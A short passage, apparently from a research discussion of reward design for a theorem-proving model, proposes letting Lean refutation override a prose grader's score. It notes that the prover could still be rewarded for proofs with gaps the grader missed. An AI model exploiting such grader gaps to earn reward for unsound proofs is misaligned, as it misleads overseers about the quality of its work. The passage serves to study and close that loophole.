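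Lean could supplement the prose grader by overriding its score only when Lean refutes a step and a separate check confirms that the translation is faithful. In that case the prover would receive a reward of 0, and otherwise it would receive the grader's score. The prover would get no extra reward when the translator fills gaps in a vague sketch, and no penalty when a correct proof fails to translate. It could still be rewarded for proofs with gaps that the grader missed.
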